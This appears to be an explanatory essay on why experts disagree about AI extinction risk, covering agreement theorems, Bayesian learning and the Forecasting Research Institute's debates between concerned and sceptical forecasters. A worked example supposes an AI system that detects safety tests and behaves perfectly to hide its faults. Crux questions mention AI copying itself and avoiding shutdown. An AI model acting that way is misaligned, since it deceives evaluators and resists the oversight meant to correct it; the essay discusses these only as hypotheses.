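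The number of rounds depends partly on how much each person knows about the evidence behind the other's probability. Aumann imagines two people who know nothing about a coin's bias. One sees a single toss land heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees a single tails and puts it at 1/3. If each knows the other saw one toss, both move to 1/2 when they exchange figures. But three heads in four tosses would also have led to 2/3, so if neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, they can't tell how far to move and may need several more rounds. Estimates of AI risk have the same problem, because "10%" could come from ten years of research or an afternoon's thought.

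Agreement reached this way can fall short of what the two people could have worked out together. Suppose someone tosses two coins, shows one to Ana and the other to Ben, and asks how likely the coins are to match. Both say 50%, so they agree at once and can learn nothing more from each other's probabilities. If they had told each other what they saw, they would have known the answer for certain. A panel that exchanges only numbers may therefore agree on a worse estimate than one that also exchanges its reasons.

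### Are lasting disagreements honest?

Cowen and Hanson (2004) apply this theory in *Are Disagreements Honest?*. They call a disagreement honest if each side respects the other's relevant abilities and accepts that the other is giving a sincere best estimate. In their example, two witnesses see a car speed past. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. If Mary wants the truth, she has no reason to favour her impression just because it is hers. If she has better eyesight, both should give her account more weight. If they don't know whose eyesight is better, they can pool their information about that too.

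This reasoning also applies to imperfect people. Cowen and Hanson point to later proofs that two sides who are nearly sure of each other's views can differ only slightly, and to others that cover people who fall short of ideal Bayesian reasoning.

The theory also implies that Mary should be unable to predict whether John's next estimate will be higher or lower than hers. Suppose she says that the car is three years old but expects John to reply with a higher number. If she trusts his judgement as much as her own, she already has a reason to raise her estimate. In real disputes, people make such predictions easily. Hinton could safely predict that LeCun's next statement about extinction will express less worry than his own, and LeCun could predict the reverse.

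If experts share a prior, their ability to predict one another's answers is better evidence that something is wrong than the length of their disagreement. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that two rational people can repeat different probabilities to each other for any number of rounds and then suddenly agree. They also proved that an outsider with only a transcript can almost never show that the speakers were irrational, however erratically their opinions change. The exception is when one of them claims complete certainty, 0% or 100%, and the other doesn't immediately accept it. Claiming certainty amounts to claiming a proof, so either the claim is unfounded or the listener is wrong to reject it. Jensen Huang's 0% chance that AI will destroy the world by 2030 is such a claim, if he means it literally. Where nobody claims certainty, a decade of published disagreement between experts doesn't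 show that any of them is irrational.

Cowen and Hanson suspect that people start out believing they reason better than others. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Most people object to such self-flattery in others, so they break a standard they claim to uphold when they flatter themselves. Cowen and Hanson call this dishonesty, but they mean something milder than lying, because they think self-deception usually hides the bias from the person who has it. They present their conclusion as tentative.

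The diagnosis fits some of the AI debate. Michael Jordan says that many people worried about extinction aren't really engineers, while Field's survey suggests that many unworried engineers don't know the basic ideas of AI safety. Each side can explain why the other is less qualified. Either explanation may be correct, but an expert who relies on one should ask whether she would find it as convincing if it counted against her.

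### Can rational people start from different priors?

The main reply to Cowen and Hanson is that people with different priors can disagree, and know that they disagree, without either making a mistake. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions do "disagree heartily" about probabilities, which might be evidence against the view that rational people share a prior. He didn't think this evidence was conclusive, since each person may suspect the other of a systematic bias.

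Aumann credits the economist John Harsanyi with the argument for a common prior, which is that two people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Some theorists instead treat a prior much like a taste, which nobody can call mistaken. Cowen and Hanson answer that this would excuse almost any belief, because the available evidence rarely settles a disputed question completely. They also describe an argument that if Mary learned that chance had given her one prior and John another, and could just as easily have swapped them, she would have little reason to trust hers more.

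That argument gives both of them a reason to doubt their starting points, but no way to choose new ones. Suppose one expert bases her prior on earlier technologies, none of which wiped out humanity, and another bases his on what has happened to animals when a more capable species arrived. Both could admit that they might have chosen differently and still not agree on how to combine the two comparisons. A common prior is easy to justify for a card game, because everyone knows what is in the pack. For a technology with no close precedent, Harsanyi's principle may be right in theory, but two careful people could still disagree widely.

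Even a shared prior may not be enough to produce agreement. According to *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, the usual argument for common priors supports only the claim that rational people reason from the same prior, not that they know what it is or that each knows the other is using it. In the card game, Ben could learn from Ana's silence about the 3 only because he knew exactly how she would have reasoned.

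*Diverging Opinions* (Andreoni and Mylovanov, 2012) reports an experiment that suggests trust in other people's reasoning matters in practice. Subjects received information about all the previous rounds, and anyone who considered the others as rational as herself could use it to work out what they had privately learned. Everyone should then have agreed, but a sizable minority kept opposing views. Experts on AI risk have no experimenter to give them this kind of information about one another.

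### Merging of opinions

Enough shared evidence can overwhelm differences in priors. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about this in 1962, which Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarises as showing that all rational and "not too opinionated" agents will agree given enough common data.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives a more precise version. Suppose two people with different priors observe the same stream of data indefinitely, and neither is "too opinionated", in the sense that neither gives zero probability to anything the other thinks possible. Both can then be certain that their forecasts will merge, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event will shrink towards zero.

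This condition is stricter than it sounds. Suppose Ana is certain that a coin lands heads exactly 50% of the time, and Ben is certain that the figure is exactly 60%. Each accepts that any particular run of a thousand tosses could happen. But over an endless run, each gives zero probability to the share of heads the other expects, so they will go on forecasting 50% and 60% for the next toss however many they watch. If each had left even a one-in-a-million chance that the other was right, their forecasts would eventually have converged. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* argues more generally that a theory of learning needs "genuine, substantive restrictions on beliefs", which means that rationality alone won't guarantee agreement.

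Merging can also take an enormous amount of evidence. Suppose that Ben starts with a 25% probability of an AI catastrophe and Ana with 0.1%, which are typical starting figures for the two sides of a debate that the Forecasting Research Institute organised between worried and sceptical forecasters. New evidence then points towards catastrophe, and they agree completely on how strong it is. Bayes' rule multiplies both their odds by the same likelihood ratio:

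| Combined likelihood ratio | Ben | Ana | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of their odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new evidence | 25% | 0.1% | 25 | 333 |
| 10 | 77% | 1% | 76 | 333 |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 50% | 50 | 333 |
| 100,000 | 99.997% | 99% | 1 | 333 |

The gap between Ben and Ana widens before it closes, and is largest at a likelihood ratio of about 55, when Ben is at 95% and Ana at 5%. Anyone surveying them at that point would report that they had become polarised, although both had updated correctly and in the same direction.

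If each warning sign has a likelihood ratio of 3, Ana would need seven signs to rise above 50% and eleven to rise above 99%. The signs would have to be independent, because ten reports of the same incident count as one. If one such sign appeared every two years, passing 99% would take her more than twenty years.

Reassuring evidence would narrow the gap between Ben and Ana much faster, at least in percentage points. Evidence ten times as likely in a safe world as in a dangerous one would lower Ben's estimate from 25% to about 3% and Ana's from 0.1% to 0.01%, shrinking the gap from 25 points to about 3. Their odds would still differ by a factor of 333, but both estimates would be low. Whether a survey finds convergence therefore depends partly on whether the evidence is reassuring or alarming, even if everyone interprets it in the same way.

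### When nobody is sure how to read the evidence

In these calculations, Ben and Ana know how strong each sign is. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) found in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that when people have to learn that too, a tiny amount of doubt about what the evidence means can prevent agreement forever.

In their basic model, the world is in one of two states, and two people publicly observe the same endless series of signals. Each signal takes one of two values, and the state determines how often each value appears. Suppose the states are "dangerous" and "safe", and each signal is an AI system failing or passing a safety test. In the standard version, both people know what share of tests the systems would fail in each state. After enough tests, the observed share of failures matches only one state, so both people learn the truth and agree.

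Acemoglu and colleagues let people be slightly unsure of those shares. The following example takes its priors of 1/3 and 2/3 from one of their cases, but the other figures are invented. Ana starts with a 33% probability that the world is dangerous. She expects systems to fail 70% of the tests if it is dangerous and 30% if it is safe, give or take half a percentage point. Ben starts at 67% and expects 72% and 28%, with the same margin. Each also allows a 1% chance that the tests reveal nothing, in which case every share of failures is equally likely whether the world is dangerous or safe.

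If the share of failures settles at 70%, Ana sees exactly what she expected in a dangerous world, and her probability rises to 99.98%. But 70% lies outside both of Ben's narrow ranges, so he concludes that the tests reveal nothing and stays at 67%. The other possible results also leave them apart:

| Long-run share of failed tests | Ana's final probability of danger | Ben's final probability of danger |
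|---|---|---|
| 70% | nearly 100% | 67% |
| 72% | 33% | nearly 100% |
| 30% | nearly 0% | 67% |
| 28% | 33% | nearly 0% |
| Anything well away from these, such as 50% | 33% | 67% |

Whatever the test results, Ana and Ben end up at least about 33 percentage points apart. Before the tests begin, each is 99% sure of learning the truth and 99% sure that the other won't. More data can't bring them closer, because they already agree on the share of failures and disagree only about what it means.

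Ben treats 70% as uninformative, which may seem odd when it is so close to his 72%. Acemoglu and colleagues use an example about nuclear inspectors to defend the general idea that evidence can support a conclusion up to a certain amount, and beyond that make people doubt how it was collected. Radioactive residue at one site in a country is strong evidence of a secret weapons programme, and residue at three sites looks like proof. But if inspectors found it in every building, they would begin to suspect their instruments.

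Whether people still end up agreeing depends on the tails of their beliefs, meaning how much probability they leave for results far from their best guess. Suppose now that Ana and Ben both start at 50%. Ana expects 60% failures in a dangerous world and 40% in a safe one, while Ben expects 90% and 10%. The share of failures settles at 60%, which Ana takes as near-proof of danger. For Ben, the result is 30 points from his guess for a dangerous world and 50 points from his guess for a safe one. Either miss would surprise him, so his conclusion depends on how much more the 50-point miss would surprise him.

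If Ben's uncertainty follows a normal distribution, large errors are far less likely than moderate ones. With a standard deviation of 10 points, he would consider the 50-point miss about 3,000 times less likely than the smaller one and become 99.97% sure that the world is dangerous. The more confident he was in his original guesses, the more completely he would agree with Ana. Thin tails, where the probability of an error falls exponentially or faster with its size, therefore preserve agreement.

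With fat tails, which fall off only as a power of the distance, very large errors are not much less likely than large ones. If the probability falls with the square of the distance, the 30-point miss is only 2.8 times as likely as the 50-point one (50² divided by 30²). Ben would then stop at about 74%, about 26 points below Ana, even though they started with the same priors about the danger and saw the same endless data. This gap closes only if their original guesses move closer together, and making both of them more confident in those guesses doesn't help.

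The general condition is a limit. Write *f* for the shape of the uncertainty, *m* for how tightly it is concentrated, *y* for the distance between the two people's best guesses in the same state, and *x* for the larger distance between one person's guess in one state and the other person's guess in the other. In this family of models, agreement survives if

*f*(*mx*) / *f*(*my*) → 0 as *m* grows

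Here *y* is 30 points and *x* is 50. The ratio goes to zero for a normal curve but stays at 0.36 for the fat-tailed curve in the example.

Fat tails are a natural way to describe doubt. Acemoglu and colleagues note that they often appear when someone would use a thin-tailed curve but isn't sure how wide it should be. An expert asked how often safety tests would fail in a world heading for disaster seems to be in that position, since nobody has observed such a world. The result shows that for any model in which people eventually agree, some very small change to their beliefs destroys the agreement. Other changes leave it intact, so the result doesn't prove that experts will disagree forever.

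Acemoglu and colleagues also found that beliefs can grow close for a long time before moving apart. This happens because a few signals give only coarse information, which people interpret similarly, while finer differences matter later. People's forecasts of the next signals still merge even as their beliefs move apart, as Blackwell and Dubins proved. Ana and Ben would end up giving the same probability that the next system fails its test. Experts could therefore come to agree on every measurable forecast about AI systems and still disagree about whether those systems will cause a catastrophe.

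### Moving apart on the same evidence

Two people can also update their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence, without either reasoning badly. Psychologists have often taken this polarisation as a sign of bias. Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp argued in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014) that it can follow from correct Bayesian updating if the disputed question is linked to another on which people already disagree.

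For example, suppose that an AI system behaves perfectly in its safety tests. Ana and Ben both start with a 10% probability that it is dangerous, and both believe the following:

| | Chance of perfect behaviour if dangerous | Chance of perfect behaviour if safe |
|---|---|---|
| The system can detect that it is in a test | 90% | 50% |
| The system can't detect this | 10% | 50% |

Suppose Ana and Ben both think there is a 10% chance that an AI system is dangerous, and then see it behave perfectly in a test. A safe system would make harmless mistakes half the time, while a dangerous one would usually hide its faults if it could detect the test. Ana thinks the system is 90% likely to be able to detect tests, and Ben thinks 10%. Ana therefore gives a dangerous system an 82% chance of behaving perfectly, and the result raises her probability of danger to about 15%. Ben gives it only an 18% chance,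 so his probability falls to about 4%.

Ana and Ben fully agreed about the danger at first, but they came to different conclusions from the evidence because they disagreed about whether the system could detect tests. If an experiment then settled that question, they would agree again, putting the danger at about 17% if the system could detect tests and about 2% if it could not. Additional perfect test results could widen their disagreement. People in a dispute like this need evidence on the question that makes them interpret the results differently, and they may not notice which question that is if they argue only about the danger.

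### Should anyone expect convergence?

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, reject an assumption they find in much of the thinking about AI alignment, which they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence". It holds that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and free from bias or coercion, would arrive at a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans. Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. A theory of AI safety could similarly replace the convergence axiom and treat disagreement as permanent.

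Their objection is strongest for values. People disagree about whether a fair division gives everyone an equal share or gives more to those who need more or have worked harder, and a better forecast wouldn't resolve that disagreement. Aumann's theorem doesn't contradict this, since it concerns the probabilities of events. Two experts could agree that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and still disagree about how much medical progress to give up in order to lower that chance to 9%. Cowen and Hanson think the theorem can cover moral questions too, but only for people who believe such questions have objectively correct answers.

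Leibo and colleagues don't assume that people will converge even on facts. They argue that the rules for what counts as good evidence are social norms, which vary between cultures like any others. In support, they cite research showing that people rely on inherited knowledge without understanding why it works, and studies of disagreements that persist despite more education and information. But they still distinguish disputes that better information and discussion might resolve from those that come from incompatible values. For disputes over values, they would stop seeking agreement and use institutions such as courts and legislatures to manage the conflict.

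The evidence they cite shows that information often fails to produce agreement, but it doesn't show that no amount of information would. AI either will or won't cause human extinction, whatever norms people use to judge the question beforehand. Still, different norms could keep experts disagreeing for a long time. If one expert counts only experimental results as evidence and another also accepts theoretical arguments, they can read all the same papers and reach different likelihood ratios.

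## What happened when disagreeing forecasters argued

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tested whether people who weigh evidence differently learn from one another when they argue at length. In a 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters worked together for months without persuading each other much about AI. In 2023 the institute asked 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk to spend eight weeks finding out why. The gap between the two sides' median estimates fell from about 25 percentage points to about 20, and some of those who changed their estimates attributed the change to the news rather than the debate. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed article in *Risk Analysis*, describes the second project, and their longer report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), gives the individual forecasts.

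### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, and the others were experts on AI or on other threats to humanity. They worked on their forecasts together, and the organisers rewarded them for sharing persuasive arguments. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. At the end, the two groups gave these median forecasts for AI:

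| By 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Experts also gave higher estimates for the risks from nuclear weapons and biological threats, but the gap was much wider for AI. The two groups often made similar forecasts about near-term AI. The experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters expected it in 2035, but both dates proved too late.

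Critics thought the tournament had been a poor test of whether argument brings forecasters closer together. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the case that AI could cause human extinction, and that two months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb it. One participant recalled that discussion within the teams had tailed off. Another hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. If these critics were right, the views of better-informed people with more time should converge more.

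### Eight weeks of argument

The 2023 project used a method called adversarial collaboration, in which opponents show that they can state each other's views fairly and then try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. For the sceptical side, the institute chose eleven people (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. For the concerned side, it looked for eleven people likely to put the risk above 10%. It began with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and recruited AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

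All the participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute's narrow definition required either that humanity die out or that, for at least a million years, its population stay below one million or the world economy stay below $1 trillion a year. A world in which AI ruled over billions of surviving people would probably not count.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator, and summarised that person's position. They also debated in an online forum. Most of the sceptics attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

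| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap between the two groups' medians narrowed by about a fifth in percentage points, and the ratio of their odds fell from 333 to about 208. Nearly all the narrowing in percentage points came from the concerned group, where six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised one. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered theirs, and the group's mean fell slightly even though its median rose.

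Even this small change may have had little to do with the arguments. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the project began, and governments and the public were starting to react. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three gave the policy response as their reason. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. A fourth had moved some probability from extinction to a takeover that people survive, which is hardly more optimistic. A fifth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and the sixth gave no reason.

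The project had no comparison group of similar people who followed the news for two months without debating anyone. Such a group might have changed its forecasts just as much. Each side had eleven people, so its median is the sixth-highest answer, and one or two people changing their minds can shift it.

The choice of participants also limits the result. In the AI Impacts survey later that year, the median researcher put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 5%. The institute had recruited people on either side of that figure and deliberately left out those near it, who may be easier to persuade. Its result is good evidence about how people with firm, opposing views respond to debate, but weak evidence about whether discussion would narrow disagreement across the whole field.

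### Did they understand each other?

Misunderstanding was probably not the main reason the sceptics and the concerned group kept disagreeing. In a survey at the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups gave similar lists. For the sceptical side, both groups listed the arguments that extinction requires many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. For the concerned side, they listed the arguments that AI is improving quickly, that nobody knows how to control an AI much more capable than people, and that commercial incentives make companies careless.

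The sceptics' account of their opponents left out the concerned group's argument that survival requires many things to go right, which reverses the sceptics' favourite argument. A reader pointed this out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary of the project. The omission matters because the two sides disagreed about which outcome to treat as the default. If survival is the default, every extra step required for extinction makes it less likely. Someone who thinks that extremely capable AI leads to extinction by default will instead count the steps needed to prevent it.

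Three of the eleven concerned participants were also dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and some people on each side thought the other had misunderstood them. Someone can list an opponent's arguments without appreciating their strength, but after a median of 80 hours, the sceptics had at least heard the case for concern.

### How to score a crux

The two sides might instead have disagreed about what AI would do in the next few years, in which case events by 2030 should bring their views closer. The participants and organisers therefore came up with about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of catastrophe by 2100. Everyone made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four more.

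A good crux has to be important and uncertain. If an AI were shown to have killed thousands of people, a sceptic might change her mind, but if she is nearly sure this won't happen by 2030, she expects to learn little from waiting until then. The score therefore multiplies the size of each possible change of mind by its probability.

In an example using figures from Rosenberg and colleagues, Ana puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down, and if that happens, she would raise her estimate to 28%. Her two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 20%, so if it doesn't happen, she should lower her estimate to 15.7%.

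The score measures how much of Ana's uncertainty the answer would remove on average. The standard measure of uncertainty about an event with probability *p* is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

which is zero when *p* is 0% or 100% and highest at 50%. With logarithms to base 10, Ana's uncertainty is 0.2173 now. It would be 0.2575 if the event happened and 0.1888 if it didn't. The value of the information is then

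0.2173 − (0.35 × 0.2575 + 0.65 × 0.1888) = 0.0045

or about 2% of her present uncertainty. Learning for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe would score 100%. The logarithms give more weight to changes near zero.

Two per cent is close to the highest score that any question with an answer by 2030 achieved for the concerned group as a whole. The median concerned participant's own best question scored higher, at about 5%, and the median sceptic's scored about 10%.

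Low scores may have causes other than stubbornness among the participants. A sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently give herself more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, because that possibility alone would put her current estimate above 0.1%. The period to 2030 is also a small part of the time to 2100, and there may be better questions that nobody thought of.

Neither faster American economic growth up to 2030 nor a law requiring companies to test AI systems before release would have changed the median estimate on either side, though both are popular topics.

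### How much the best crux would close the gap

Learning the answer to a question can inform two people without bringing their views closer together, so the institute also calculated how far apart each pair of opponents would be after learning it. The strongest question was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs.

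The pair that Rosenberg and colleagues use to illustrate it have the aliases Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, who was concerned:

| | Blake's estimate | Yael's estimate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave METR a 15% chance of finding these abilities and Yael gave it 31.5%. The institute combined the two figures by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which comes to about 22%. The gap would be 30.3 points if METR found the abilities and 19.2 if it didn't, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points. Answering this question, one of the best that 22 people could find in two months, would therefore be expected to narrow the gap of nearly 23 points by about one point.

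The published figure for this pair is a 5.35% reduction because the institute measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale. It calculated how much adopting Yael's estimate would improve Blake's forecasting score if Yael were right, and how much adopting Blake's estimate would improve Yael's score if Blake were right. The sum of the two equals the gap between their probabilities multiplied by the gap between their log odds.

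Even the one-point reduction depends on whose forecast of the METR result is better. With Yael's 31.5% instead of the combined 22%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, necessarily, because Yael can't expect to become less worried on average. With Blake's 15%, it falls to about 20.9. Answering the question is therefore likely to bring them closer only if Blake is right that METR probably won't find anything.

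Most of the expected narrowing between Yael, the more worried forecaster, and Blake, the more sceptical one, comes from years passing without a bad finding. Yael would then worry a little less and Blake would hardly change, so they would not meet in the middle. A bad finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but the sceptics thought there was only a 1% chance of one.

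The answers to other questions would push the groups apart. One was whether at least three of five named safety researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their own estimates of the chance of catastrophe. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change theirs. Both sides thought this unlikely, and if it didn't happen, the concerned group would become slightly more worried. Each side cared most about a change of mind among people it already trusted. For the sceptics as a group, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried.

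The two groups also wanted different evidence about AI itself. A theoretical solution to the problem of controlling advanced AI would cut the concerned group's median estimate to 2% but leave the sceptics' median unchanged. The sceptics were more interested in whether technology capable of killing everyone would exist and whether AI systems would try to gain power.

A longer-term question, whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, caused a different problem. The concerned group's median forecast was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and the two groups' forecasts did not overlap. But the participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 would take it as a sign of greater danger, eight as a sign of less, and four as neither. Some thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others that AI had become powerful enough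 to be dangerous. Both groups included people of each opinion, so such growth could occur without settling their argument.

### Closer agreement over a thousand years

The groups disagreed much less when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider set of harms caused by AI or its misuse. These harms included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

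| | Concerned | Sceptics | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 20 | 208 |
| Any of the wider set of harms by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27 | 6.5 |
| Any of the wider set within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.6 |

Including less extreme harms accounts for most of the fall in the ratio between the two groups' odds, although it slightly widens the gap in percentage points. Extending the period then closes most of the remaining gap, because the sceptics place much of their probability after 2100. Their median is 12% for the following century and 20% for the eight centuries after that, compared with 3% and 1% for the concerned group.

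This suggests that many of the sceptics doubted the speed and completeness of an AI disaster more than they doubted that AI was dangerous. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Their views still didn't converge with the other side's, because nobody changed an estimate. The practical difference is also large, since a danger three centuries away leaves much more time to prepare than one thirty years away.

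Both groups also expected powerful AI by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would by then outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. But the median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the concerned participants. The sceptics expected the last few per cent of tasks to take a long time, as they have for self-driving cars. They also expected physical skills to lag behind mental ones, and gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI and then not use it widely.

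The project's forecasts for the year 3023 deserve the least trust, and participants on both sides admitted they were guessing about the distant future.

### Different worldviews, or different burdens of proof?

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to beliefs that go beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

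Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned whether a preference for theory is part of a worldview. One asked whether the concerned group reasons this way about every subject or only about AI, since the second would look like special pleading. Another suggested that the difference comes from the positions themselves, because people who expect the future to resemble the past can point to the record, while those who expect a break with it have to explain why, which takes several steps.

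That seems a fair explanation of why the arguments look so different, but it doesn't make the longer ones more reliable. As a third commenter replied, long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong, and this one had failed to persuade people chosen for their accuracy. But the sceptics' record of accuracy was on short-range questions, and anyone who assumed that the future would resemble the past would have missed every real break in history. The institute could test the first reader's suspicion by running the same exercise on an unrelated subject.

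### Where the arguments part

A computer analysis of podcast interviews also suggests that experts disagree about AI risk mainly because they expect different things to happen. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examined 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews that often features AI researchers, from 2018 to March 2026. The study used language models to break each guest's argument into its premises and sort them into five types: facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their answers and decided the final result.

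On existential risk, they compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one, over 9,000 pairs in all, and found that 82% of the pairs reached conclusions that nobody could consistently hold together. Within those pairs they looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the two speakers settled their other differences. On average, root disagreements divided up as follows:

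| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the remainder. The first column is included because speakers can only clash over premises they use. Causal claims and forecasts account for about two thirds of the disagreement. If clashes occurred at random, facts would be the largest source, because they are the most common premises.

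One of the pairs is LeCun and Yampolskiy, who gave separate interviews. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about a forecast, whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about a causal claim, whether many well-behaved AIs could contain the damage from a bad one. They also disagree about whether people's long record of finding countermeasures to new technology is evidence about a disaster that allows no second attempt.

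Koçak and colleagues think such findings show where research could help, since evidence may eventually settle a forecast and experiments can test some causal claims. The debate about AI and jobs looked similar, and forecasts alone made up nearly half of its root disagreements. In the debate about AI companions, speakers appeared to differ more over values and over what counts as a real relationship, but the sample was too small to be sure.

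These percentages describe what podcast guests say in public, which may not be what convinced them. About three quarters of the conclusions also rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated and the models had to infer. Two human reviewers found no problem with 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but their check did not cover the later step of identifying the root disagreements. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that disputes about how far to trust theory were important, and these have no obvious place among the five types.

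### How capable, or how consequential?

People who disagree about the effects of AI may disagree about how capable AI will become, or about what capable AI will do. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, designed a survey to separate the two. They questioned economists, staff at AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public about three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a useful assistant, in the moderate one it can do five-day software jobs without help, and in the rapid one it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Respondents gave the probability of each scenario, then forecast the American economy under each.

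An invented example shows why this helps. Ana gives rapid progress a 50% chance and expects annual growth of 3% if it happens. Ben gives it a 40% chance and expects 7%. Both expect 2% otherwise. Overall, Ana forecasts 2.5% growth and Ben 4%. If Ben adopted Ana's probability of rapid progress, his forecast would rise to 4.5% and the gap would widen. If he instead adopted her view of how rapid progress affects growth, his forecast would fall to 2.4% and the gap would almost disappear. The gap therefore comes mostly from their disagreement about effects, which their overall forecasts alone couldn't show.

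Karger and colleagues found the same pattern among real experts. Most of the variance in long-run forecasts came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less came from different beliefs about how fast AI would improve. Economists on average gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario they expected growth of 3.5%, well below the explosive growth some theorists predict, and their forecasts for that scenario varied much more than their overall forecasts. Differences within each group were also larger than differences between groups, so whether someone is an economist or works for an AI company is a fairly weak guide to their forecast.

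The 2023 debate was about extinction rather than economic growth, but it followed a similar pattern. Both sides put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%, but their estimates of the chance that it would end in catastrophe differed more than a hundredfold. If this pattern is general, better measurements of what AI can do will settle less than people hope. Capability still matters to the dispute about catastrophe, since the two sides were four centuries apart on when AI would replace people as the main influence on the future.

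### Whether it is worth arguing

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute once hoped that long conversations would settle such disagreements among safety researchers. He estimates very roughly that he spent 100 hours trying to reach agreement with Paul Christiano, a leading researcher with a more hopeful view, and about another 100 with four other people. He tried moderated discussions, written exchanges and live debates. None noticeably sped up agreement, and he concluded that another hour with an established opponent was a poor use of time. He admits that a more skilful persuader might have done better, and that Christiano could reasonably regard him as the stubborn one.

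This is one man's recollection of conversations he ran himself, but like the institute's result, it suggests that people can share a profession and many concerns and still disagree. Soares and Christiano both work on AI safety, and both were among the five researchers whose opinions the concerned group most wanted to know.

Opponents in other fields don't often change each other's minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2026) reports a survey of 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. About 34% said someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. The sample includes only people who finished their projects, so the true rate of success is probably lower. Laboratory disputes are also easier to settle than disputes about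 extinction, because the two sides can run an experiment together and see the result within months.

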